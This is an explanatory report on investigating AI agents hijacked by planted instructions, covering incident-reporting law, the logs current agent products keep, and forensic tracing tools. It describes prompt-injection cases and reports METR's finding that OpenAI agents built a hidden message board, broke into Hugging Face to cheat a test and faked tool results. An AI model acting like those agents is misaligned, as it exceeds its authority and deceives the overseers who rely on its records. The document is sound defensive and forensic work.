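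| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a market surveillance authority | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |

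### The retailer's report

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the easiest of these rules to apply because the retailer doesn't need to know why the agent sent the file. Accidental disclosure and theft both count as breaches, so the duty is the same whether the cause was planted text, a model error or a stolen password. If the retailer was reasonably certain of the leak when the employee found the message, it must notify the authority by 10:00 on Friday. It can report what it knows by then and add the rest later.

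The retailer must also tell the customers if the leak puts them at high risk. A leak of names and furniture orders may not do so, but a leak of bank details probably would. Even if a breach is too minor to report, the retailer must keep a record of it that the authority can inspect.

### The vendor's report

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in "products with digital elements", which include most software that connects to a network. Most of the rest of the Act applies from December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers products sold before then. The duty applies to manufacturers and, to a limited extent, to organisations that support open-source software. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes it too broadly as applying to "all entities".

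The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This seems broad enough to cover an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, even if a CNA would not assign a CVE. But the duty to report an exploited flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, so EchoLeak, which had no known victims, would not have triggered the duty. The retailer's outgoing message is not enough either, because a model error could have produced it. The hidden instructions and a log showing that the agent opened the price list just before sending the file would be much stronger evidence.

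The vendor may have to report even without that evidence, because the definition of a severe incident doesn't require a malicious actor. In its first report, the vendor only has to indicate whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts.

The European Commission published guidance in July on when the reporting deadlines start to run. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission wants this read in line with existing GDPR guidelines. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to look to it. If the retailer writes to the vendor at noon on Tuesday and the vendor confirms the problem at 15:00, the early warning is due by 15:00 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 15:00 on Friday.

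A customer's complaint can therefore start the process, as Addleshaw Goddard point out. It is less clear what happens if nobody reads the complaint, as may have happened with Khan's report to Cline. The reporting form won't settle such a dispute, because none of the fields that ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists for an exploited vulnerability records when the manufacturer became aware of it. The form also has no field for the model or the planted content, and the CVE number is optional. ENISA must report on trends every two years, but it will struggle to count hijackings unless vendors mention them in their descriptions.

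A vendor that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Vendors must also inform affected users, so the retailer should learn about any protective steps it can take.

Cline's compromise happened almost seven months before these duties began. The Act largely exempts free software that nobody monetises, so whether it covered a similar case today would depend partly on how the project makes money. If the Act applied, the duty to report might begin before any malicious release, because the Act counts an incident as severe if it is "capable of leading" to malicious code. Cline received a warning about stolen publishing credentials a week before version 2.3.0 appeared. A manufacturer that investigated such a warning and found it credible would probably have to report it within 24 hours.

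### Why the AI laws don't apply

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions and some safety components of regulated products. An agent that reads suppliers' emails is not normally high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of job applicants' files by a hiring agent could arguably qualify.

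Even then, the hiring agent's provider would have no duty to report yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents and was due to take effect in August 2026. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

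The duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Under Article 55, developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The retailer's leak probably does not count as a serious incident because it is small and only indirectly connected to the model. The developer may also never hear about it. The developer would have a stronger reason to report if the same weakness in its model had caused leaks at hundreds of companies.

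California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of the following:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
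- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hijacking that stole $500,000 from each of 1,000 companies would cause $500 million in damage, which is below the financial threshold.

### The duty to keep logs

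Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the resulting logs that are under their control. They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that these articles don't define a log format for an agent's session.

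The Omnibus postponed all three articles, so in December 2026 the AI Act does not require anyone to keep an agent's logs. When the rules begin to apply, they will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and have no duty under the Act to log what it does unless the design changes significantly, which gives the vendor little incentive to redesign an agent that keeps poor records.

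Six months is a reasonable but not generous minimum for keeping logs. Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. A customer with six months of logs could then have searched back to 11 December 2024, which covers the whole period after the report but little of the time before it. Longer retention would help investigators but somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

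Keeping logs also doesn't guarantee that they are useful. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that nobody could match the agents' tool-call logs to the decisions they belonged to. This is a legal problem for an American lender, because US law requires it to give accurate reasons when it refuses credit. Yet the main US supervisory guidance on banks' models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

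### Where a hijacking falls between the rules

The vendor in the invented case probably has to report under the Cyber Resilience Act because the retailer installed the vendor's program. The Act would probably not have applied if the retailer had used the same agent through a web browser. Addleshaw Goddard explain that the Act covers downloaded apps and browser extensions, but generally not web applications unless they support the functions of a covered product. The same hijacking could be reportable in a vendor's desktop app but not on its website. It is hard to tell whether the Act covers a product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers but which many people use from within installed Office programs.

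Some hosted services fall under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to report significant incidents. But countries differ on which event starts the reporting deadline and who receives the report. A leak at one furniture retailer also may not count as significant for a provider with thousands of customers.

Some harm is too small or of the wrong kind to trigger a reporting duty. In the caterer's case, the agent paid a deposit to a stranger. If no personal data leaked, the customer has nothing to report under the GDPR, and losing one deposit is unlikely to count as serious harm to property under the AI Act. The agent's vendor may still have to report if the customer had installed the program, but if the agent was a hosted service, the incident may go unreported.

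A deployer with a duty to report may also lack the evidence, because a vendor that hosts the agent probably holds the most complete logs. Even after December 2027, Articles 19 and 26 will not entitle the retailer to a copy, although the authorities will be able to request a high-risk system's logs from its provider. Under the GDPR, however, a vendor that handles personal data on the retailer's behalf must tell it about a breach without undue delay and help it meet its own duties. The duty to help covers only information the vendor has, so a retailer should agree on log retention before signing the contract.

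### The case for wider mandatory reporting

Wider reporting would make repeated attacks easier to recognise. If the same price list hijacked agents at 40 retailers, data protection authorities might receive 40 notices about files sent to the wrong person, with nothing to connect them. A vendor that hosted all 40 agents could see the pattern, but it might not have to tell anyone except its customers. If reporting were mandatory, regulators would also learn of cases that never reach the press or the public databases.

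The most obvious objection to a new reporting duty is its cost. A company may already have to send different reports about one event to different authorities. Banks, for example, must report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major. The EU is considering a single entry point for these reports, but according to Addleshaw Goddard this would not change the thresholds or deadlines. Lawmakers justified the Omnibus partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected", although they blamed late standards and slow national preparations, not incident reporting. A new duty would cost less if it used the Cyber Resilience Act's existing platform, where a manufacturer files each report only once.

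Companies also worry about confidentiality, because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. The Cyber Resilience Act allows a CSIRT to delay sharing a report for security reasons, and reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability. But CSIRTs must pass relevant information to market surveillance authorities, which can order a product off the market, so a vendor still has a reason to hope that an incident doesn't qualify for reporting.

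The risk of over-reporting depends on what triggers the duty to report. In the simulated bank that Yun and colleagues studied, a duty to report every run in which planted text reached the agent would have produced 21 reports for each confirmed incident that an injection could explain. Limiting the duty to cases where an agent took a harmful action would remove most of the excess reports.

The case for extending the existing duty to hosted agents is stronger than the case for requiring companies to report every attempt. But an extended duty would still miss hijackings that nobody notices, and it could discourage companies from looking for them, since a vendor that never investigates may never become "reasonably certain" of anything. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside a logging duty, which the EU has just postponed.

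Until the law changes, anyone can voluntarily report a flaw or incident in a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. If a victim reports an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. This gives the retailer another way to reach a vendor that doesn't answer its emails, although CSIRTs may handle mandatory reports first.

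## Collecting the logs that current products keep

Because the AI Act's logging duties have been postponed, what investigators can learn about a hijacking usually depends on what each product records by default and how soon it deletes those records. Some products keep the full text of everything an agent read, while others keep little more than a list of file names.

### The order of collection

The furniture retailer's staff should collect the evidence roughly in the order in which it is likely to disappear:

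1. the running session, its temporary files and the agent's stored memory
2. the agent framework's logs and settings
3. logs from the tools and accounts the agent used, such as the mail server and sign-in records
4. network records
5. the price list, or any web page the agent read

If the price list is on the supplier's website, the supplier or an attacker could change it at any moment, so a second person should copy it while colleagues collect the other evidence.

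In Claude Code, the first group can disappear quickly. A session can have a temporary folder for drafts and helper scripts, and Anthropic warns that the operating system may clear this folder, for instance when the computer restarts. Restarting a suspect machine could therefore delete scripts that a hijacked agent wrote. Claude Code also keeps a small file for each running session and removes it when the session ends.

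Framework logs last longer, but often not by much. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna estimates that relevant data expires within seven to 30 days in many deployments. That period starts when the agent acts, so a company that discovers a leak after four weeks may have two days left. Responders should copy the logs on the first day and pause automatic deletion if they can.

Staff should also copy the agent's settings before changing them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log the version of the system prompt, any changes to models, plugins and permissions, and whether a person approved each tool call. If staff tighten the agent's permissions before saving the old ones, they may be unable to show what it was allowed to do when it was hijacked.

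The mail server's own log can show whether and when the file left the company and who it was sent to. Network records usually show the destination and size of a transfer but not its encrypted contents. They are most useful for finding transfers that are missing from the agent's log.

Responders need the original email or the source code of the web page the agent read, not a screenshot. A copy of the page made a day later is good evidence of what the page contained at that point, but weaker evidence of what the agent read. The page may have changed in between, and a website can send an agent different text from what it sends a person's browser.

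Responders should calculate a hash of each file they copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can later show that the copy is intact. The Isle of Man centre also suggests storing hashes of prompts, with details such as the time and user, when the full text is too sensitive to keep. This would help only if the retailer still had a copy of the text to compare, because nobody can read an unknown instruction from a hash. The comparison would also fail if even one character had changed.

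### What five products record

The table compares four records that a customer can collect with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | Claude Code local files | Claude Enterprise Compliance API | ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Message numbers only | Full text | Full text | A log of conversation messages | Optional |
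| Retrieved content | Names, locations and identifiers of files and emails | Full text of anything that passed through a tool | Included in the content of tool calls | No separate log listed | Optional |
| Tool arguments and results | Plugin names, type of access, success or failure | Yes | Yes | Separate logs for apps, Codex and custom agents | Optional |
| Model's reasoning | No | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No separate field |
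| On by default? | Yes, if the organisation uses auditing | Yes | No | Available with Enterprise and Edu plans | Message text is off |
| Kept for | Not stated for Copilot (180 days for other companies' AI apps) | 30 days by default | Chats for as long as the customer chooses, activity records for six years | 30 days | As long as the deployer chooses |
| Who can read it | Staff with access to Microsoft's audit search | Anyone who can open the user's files | Holders of an access key | Staff and tools with access to the compliance platform | Whoever the deployer allows |

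#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot's audit log is the easiest to obtain, because Microsoft creates it automatically for any organisation that uses auditing. Each entry includes the user, the time, and the files, emails and other resources that Copilot opened. A flag marks any resource in which Microsoft's software detected an injection. The entry doesn't include the text of the prompt, the answer or anything Copilot read.

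An investigator who suspects an attack like EchoLeak could use the log to list every occasion when Copilot opened an email from outside the company together with confidential files. To tell whether any of these was an attack, the investigator would still need the email, to see whether it contained instructions, and Copilot's answer, to see what Copilot did with them. Microsoft displays the text of prompts and responses in a different part of Purview, its compliance service, and recommends eDiscovery tools, which companies use to find documents for legal cases, for detailed interaction data. If somebody has deleted the email, the investigator may be unable to find it from its identifier in the audit log.

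The log also doesn't identify the device, so an investigator needs the sign-in records to distinguish an employee's laptop from a thief's. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* reports that some Copilot audit records lacked data about the files Copilot had used until Microsoft fixed the problem, so a file's absence from a record from before the fix doesn't prove that Copilot never opened it.

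#### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to a transcript on the user's disk, including file contents, command output and pasted text. If an agent read a planted instruction in a code repository, the transcript should contain the instruction's exact wording.

These files are easy to lose. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days, although it keeps those from its desktop app until somebody sets a limit. A user can also turn off transcripts or delete a project's history with one command. When an agent runs on a temporary build machine, its transcript disappears with the machine unless somebody has copied it elsewhere. That risk applies to cases such as Cline's, where the agent ran in an automated GitHub workflow.

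The transcripts are also poorly protected. Anthropic stores them unencrypted, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so any password that a command prints will appear in the transcript in plain text. Investigators should treat their copies as confidential and replace any credentials they find in them. Fortuna also points out that an agent with write access to its own logs could falsify them. A hijacked coding agent often runs with its user's permissions, so investigators need to check its transcript against a record that the agent could not change.

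OpenAI's Codex also keeps local files. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, these include a history file, unless the user has turned it off, and other logs. Investigators can't read the model's full reasoning in these files because Codex receives it only in encrypted form.

#### Claude and ChatGPT for companies

An enterprise export can survive the loss of a laptop because the provider holds the data. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts on Anthropic's servers that combine prompts, responses and tool activity in one record per session. These transcripts are probably the most useful record in the table for the customer's security team. But Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains that only the organisation's Primary Owner can turn on the API. A company should have this done before an incident, since the Primary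 Owner may be unavailable when one happens.

Anthropic also offers an audit log with a confusingly similar purpose. An organisation's owners can export 180 days of it, but the export contains only chat identifiers, without titles or text. An investigator with only this export could tell that an employee had used a particular chat, but not what Claude read or did in it.

Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models get much less. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* states that the Compliance API doesn't log these customers' interactions with the model and has no history from before they turned it on. The API does cover events such as logins and changes to settings. Whether a company has a full transcript can therefore depend on which product it bought, even when the model is the same. If the retailer's agent used Claude in this way, the only complete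 record of the session might be the one the German vendor's program kept on the retailer's computers.

Retention periods also differ within a single product. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists six, including six years for activity records and a period the customer chooses for chats and files. A company that deletes chats after a month could therefore still have a record of a suspicious session years later but be unable to read it. The API also logs every query it receives, which helps an investigator show who has looked at the evidence.

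OpenAI offers ChatGPT's enterprise customers logs to which it only adds entries, and a separate way to query the current state of the workspace. Investigators should collect both, because a query made on Tuesday may not return a conversation deleted on Monday, while the log should still have it. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a tool that copies this data, says that the tool can fetch only the last 30 days of most log types because of a limit on OpenAI's side. Companies that want a longer history have to export the logs regularly.

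### Telemetry and OpenTelemetry

Coding agents can also send a running record of their activity to another computer, which protects the record from a hijacked agent and from a 30-day deletion rule. Claude Code and Codex leave this feature off by default, and turning it on doesn't capture the text.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes separate settings for logging the user's prompts, the details of tool calls and the content of tool results. An administrator who turns on only basic telemetry would learn that a tool ran, when, and whether it worked. The record wouldn't contain the command the agent ran, and would usually omit the name of a connector's tool. OpenAI's Codex leaves the text of prompts out of its logs unless the customer asks for it, and the event for each tool result includes only a snippet of the output.

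Even with every setting on, the record may be incomplete. Claude Code cuts long text at about 61,000 characters by default, so an instruction near the end of a very long page could be missing. Administrators can instead save complete copies of the requests to the model to disk. Each copy contains the whole conversation up to that point, so the files grow quickly and include everything private that the agent has read.

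Telemetry does include some information that is hard to find elsewhere. Codex records whether a person or a setting approved each tool call. So does Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which also records an identifier that links everything it did in response to a single prompt. When tracing is on, Claude Code can also attach an identifier to its requests to Anthropic and to outside connectors. If Anthropic and the companies running the connectors store that identifier, they could match their records of the same run.

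Both products send their data using OpenTelemetry. Its conventions for generative AI define names for each piece of information but don't store any of it. The only details that *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires are the type of operation and the model provider. The messages sent to the model, its output and its standing instructions are all optional, partly because they are likely to contain personal data. A product can therefore follow the conventions without recording anything the agent read.

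If a product does record the messages, the conventions make them quite useful. The messages must be in the order the model received them, and an identifier links each tool result to the call that produced it. The result is labelled as coming from a tool, but the label doesn't identify who wrote the text.

The conventions were also still in development in May, with no public date for a stable version, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep using the older version of the conventions it already uses by default, so two frameworks at the same company may store the same fact under different names. An investigator who searches for only one name could wrongly conclude that the other framework did not record that fact.

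### Collection tools

An investigator can copy these files by hand, but software can make the work faster and more consistent. *AgentDFIR*, a free open-source program, collects files from Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents. It hashes each file during copying, logs who handled the evidence, and arranges the agent's actions on a timeline. It avoids running suspect programs and removes invisible characters from text before displaying it.

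The program grades the evidence for each action. An action is "reported" if the model only wrote that it had done it, "observed" if the transcript contains the tool call, and "corroborated" if there is a matching record from the operating system or the network. These grades would help the retailer avoid treating an agent's own account of its work as proof.

*AgentTrace*, another open-source tool, instead combines seven types of existing log, including OpenTelemetry data, connector logs and network records, and looks for patterns such as an injection followed by a data transfer. It is still at version 0.1.0, and its developers have tested it only on invented data. Its Python package is named "agentdfir", so somebody looking for the first tool could easily install this one by mistake.

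AgentDFIR also seems little used. It has six stars on GitHub, which is a rough measure of interest. Investigators can reasonably use either tool to organise evidence, but they should keep the original files and check important findings by hand.

Neither tool can show that a log was accurate before it was collected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that ordinary agent telemetry assumes that records can be edited and that the same party produces and uses them. Such records are fine for fixing bugs but weak evidence in a dispute. If the retailer blames the vendor's program for the leak, the vendor can ask how anyone knows that the retailer's staff didn't change the log before it was collected. A matching entry from the mail provider would answer that question better than a hash calculated on Tuesday.

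### What METR could establish with better records

In August 2026 the research organisation METR published an investigation of the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had full transcripts, which are much richer evidence than these products provide. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and no outsider had hijacked them, but the investigation shows how much such transcripts can reveal.

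METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

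The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that started the board, the one that found working Hugging Face credentials, and another that handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. It also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

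A log of tool calls alone would have shown most of the actions but little about why the model took them. In a hijacking, similar reasoning might show that the model treated a line in a price list as an instruction. Yet Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their proposed recorder because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it. Most customers can't get the raw reasoning anyway.

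METR also checked how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The retailer could run a smaller version of this check by sampling messages that the mail server attributes to the agent and looking for the matching tool calls. If several are missing, the agent's log is incomplete and the retailer shouldn't rely on it to show what the agent didn't do.

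The records still had serious gaps. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate when each action happened. It validated its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Many transcripts were also missing small pieces, often because the agents' working environments had been reset.

At least 96 of the transcripts also contained false tool results, because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. These false results are the best published evidence that investigators should compare an agent's transcript with outside records, even when the transcript looks complete.

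The choice of transcripts affected the findings too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 from agents that had used the message board, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. An investigator who collects only sessions with a known sign of attack may similarly miss the earlier session in which the agent saved a planted instruction to its memory.

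Reading so much material took about $400,000 worth of AI use, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. The retailer has only one agent and one afternoon of suspicious activity to investigate, so a person can read the whole transcript.

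### The records most often missing

Judging by the products' defaults, investigators will most often lack the following:

| Missing record | How the gap shows | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| Text of what the agent read | The log identifies an email or page, but nobody can tell whether it contained instructions | The mailbox, a backup or a web archive |
| Tool arguments | The mail tool ran successfully, but the log doesn't include the recipient or the attachment | The mail server's log |
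| Source of approval | The action went ahead, but it is unclear whether a person or a setting allowed it | Saved settings, the user's own account |
| Time of each action | Nobody can tell whether the agent read the price list before or after it sent the file | Logs from the mail server and website |
| Settings and versions | A test of the same task gives a different result, perhaps because the permissions or the model have changed | Change histories and backups |
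| Model's reasoning | An address appears in both the user's request and the price list, and nothing shows which one the agent used | Other details that appear in only one of them |
| Whole sessions | The agent seems to have been idle | The model provider's usage records, logs from the services it used |

A missing session is the easiest gap to overlook, because an expired or disabled log looks the same as a period when nobody used the agent. If the retailer finds no transcript for Monday, it should ask the German vendor or the model's developer whether the account was in use. Charges for thousands of words of input at the time the file left would show that the agent was running and that its record is missing.

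## Tracing a harmful action back to its source

The furniture retailer now has the agent's transcript, the mail server's log and a copy of the supplier's price list. They show that the agent opened the price list on Monday and then emailed the customer file to a stranger. They don't yet show that opening the price list caused the agent to send the file. The agent had read other emails that day, and it could have chosen the wrong recipient by mistake.

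Yao and colleagues divide existing tracing methods into three groups. An investigator can follow recorded links between tool calls, score each passage of the model's input by how much it contributed to the action, or remove a suspect passage and rerun the agent.

| Method | Records it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Following recorded links | Every tool call in order, with its arguments and results, and everything the agent saved to memory | Planted text can change what the agent decides without any of its words appearing in a later call |
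| Scoring passages | The model's full input and output, plus the inside of the model or an open model as a substitute | Legitimate material also scores highly, and the scores don't connect the steps of a longer attack |
| Removing and rerunning | The agent's complete state from before it read the suspect text, and stand-ins for its tools | The harm may not recur even when nothing has changed |

### Following recorded links

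Like the caterer's customer, the retailer can start by searching the text of everything the agent read for the stranger's address. For ordinary programs, security tools automate this kind of search by marking data from an untrusted source and following it from one variable to the next.

An agent's actions can be hard to trace in ways that a program's aren't. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions and puts a patient's confidential details into a memo in its own words, so a search for the original wording finds nothing. In another example, planted text changes which tool the agent calls. The paper argues that this kind of influence leaves no data in the call, although in the example the attacker's web address appears in both the planted text and the call. The trail can also cross sessions. An agent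 may save a document to its memory on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday, and the log of Thursday's session won't show where the document came from.

The tool NeuroTaint analyzes complete logs after the event. It labels outside content, keeps the label while the content is stored in the agent's memory, and compares passages by meaning as well as wording. If it finds no resemblance between a suspect source and a later action, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have acted the same way without that source. It doesn't rerun the agent to check. On 400 scenarios built by its developers, 92.1% of the flows from source to action that NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones.

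A flow of information isn't necessarily an attack, though. The retailer's agent was supposed to read the price list and use its contents. NeuroTaint reports that content from the list reached an outgoing email, and the user has to judge whether it should have.

### AgentTracer and the user's request

AgentTracer, a tool Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to make that judgement by comparing each action with what the user asked for. It starts from an action already known to be wrong, such as the email to the stranger, and takes the part of the log between that action and the user's last request before it.

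It builds a graph from this stretch. One point stands for the user's request, and the others for things the agent obtained or changed, such as a web page, an email or a deleted file. Each link is a tool call, running from the item that prompted it to the item it produced. Tool records alone often don't show what prompted a call, so a language model infers this from the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand.

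AgentTracer next works out what the user authorised. Requests are usually vague, so it fills in the details from a knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation. For each kind, the knowledge base lists the steps normally required and the limits that apply. If the retailer's employee had asked the agent to update the catalogue with the supplier's new prices, the agent could open the list and edit the catalogue, but it could not email customer data. AgentTracer checks the action, its target and any constraints, such as an amount or a required confirmation. A user can also authorise an agent to take certain details from a document. An agent told to pay a bill can take the payee and the amount from the bill, but not further tasks.

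The last step is to follow the unauthorised calls backwards from the known harm. If the chain begins with outside content, AgentTracer identifies that content as the injection source and the call that fetched it as the injection point. If the chain begins anywhere else, AgentTracer doesn't classify the event as an injection, because the agent may have misunderstood its task.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two benchmarks. They mixed the attacks into five months of ordinary logs from OpenAI's Codex, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 background tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact log line where the planted text came in for 94.17% of the attacks. On average, 93.56% of the calls in its reconstructed chains belonged to the attack, and it recovered about 90% of the attack's calls.

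The 9,000 background calls made the test less difficult than it might seem, because AgentTracer starts from a known harmful action and can discard most of the log before analysing anything. The more impressive result comes from testing the tool with parts replaced. On a separate set of 100 attacks, the full version located 91% of the injection points. Replacing the structured comparison with a language model's direct judgement of whether each call was authorised reduced accuracy to 64%. Linking the calls by time order instead of by reasoning reduced it to 74%.

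That second drop matters to investigators who have no reasoning records, including customers of many current products. Yao and colleagues recommend AgentTracer for agents that write down their reasoning before each tool call, and they expect it to do worse on agents that don't. AgentTracer also can't trace what happens inside a script that the agent runs. If the price list had led the agent to run a program that sent the file, an investigator would need the operating system's records to see the transfer.

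Planted text stored in memory is also harder to trace, because the search stops at the user's latest request. AgentTracer can in principle go back to the earlier session in which the agent saved the text. In a trial with 45 such cases, it found more than 85% of the injection points, but Yao and colleagues consider the sample too small to generalize from.

### Origin and the program's source code

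Even if the retailer proves that the price list carried the instructions, the vendor may not know where they entered its program. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Origin, a tool that searches an application's source code for the function call through which the malicious content first entered.

The main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that produces research reports. A user complains that one report contains false information. Using the log, an analyst can rule out manipulated web pages and fabrication by the model. The remaining explanation is a poisoned document in the application's own collection. The source code has 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. Log messages help the analyst exclude uninvolved parts of the program, but 1,518 calls remain. Judging a single call can mean reading several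 functions, so checking them all by hand would take hours.

Origin first groups the program's functions by the kind of information they handle, such as user messages, stored documents or prompt text. The analyst can then ask for every path by which stored documents reach a prompt that affects an output. This query returns a graph, and the analyst picks a start and an end from it for a second, narrower query. In each of eight attack incidents across five applications, this process left one candidate, which was the right one. The first query alone cut the material to inspect to between 6% and 36% of its original size.

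After finding the call, the analyst can identify the poisoned file and have it deleted if the program logged what it passed to the call. If it didn't, Origin at least shows the developers where to add a log entry for next time.

Origin requires the source code, and developers must label the functions that handle outside or stored information. These made up 2.4% to 8.9% of all functions in the five applications. Cai, Kim and Liu recruited four people to test the labelling step, but they report no trial of outside investigators using Origin on an unfamiliar incident. The perfect score may therefore partly reflect who was using the tool.

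The larger restriction is that Origin covers only applications in which the program fixes the order of the steps. In an agent such as OpenClaw, the model runs in a loop and chooses each tool call, so investigators usually can't tell from the source code which tool brought in the planted text. Origin did succeed with the coding agent SWE-agent, which contains such a loop, because the text entered before the loop began and the damage appeared after it ended. The retailer's agent chooses its own tools as it works through the mail, so Origin would probably be little help there.

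### Scoring passages of the input

Scoring methods examine one output of the model rather than the chain of tool calls. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, because most tokens in an influential passage carry little weight and would pull down a simple average. It also repeats the measurement on random selections of passages, because several influential passages in the same input can divide the attention between them.

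On one set of questions, 95% of the passages that AttnTrace picked were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious ones. Both figures were 80% for *TracLLM* (2025), an older method that alters the input many times and measures how the output's probability changes. This took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about ten for AttnTrace. Both methods start from an output that somebody already knows is wrong.

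Most companies can't see the attention weights of the model they use. Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest running the same input through an open model instead. This shows which passages influence the open model, but the original model may have responded to different ones. The company would also need the exact input, including the framework's standing instructions, which customers often don't have.

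A harmless passage can also score highly. If the agent sent an email containing customers' names and addresses, for example, the customer file would probably score highly. Scoring can narrow a very long input to a few passages, but a person must still read them and work out which contain instructions from someone who had no authority to direct the agent.

Another tool, *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by searching for the planted text itself. It applies a detector trained to recognise fragments of instructions to groups of passages. In a forensic test, each of 30 products had seven genuine reviews and three in which an attacker had hidden parts of one instruction. Against the simpler of two attacks, PromptLocate wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine reviews and missed 2% of the planted ones. For a standard detector that examined each review separately, these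 rates were 60% and 69%.

PromptLocate is designed for text already known to contain an injection. Finding planted text also doesn't show that the attack worked. The simpler attack changed the summary for only 30% of the products, yet PromptLocate found nearly all the planted reviews. If it found instructions in the retailer's price list, the retailer would have proof of an attempt but would still need to show that the agent had followed those instructions.

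### Removing the text and running the agent again

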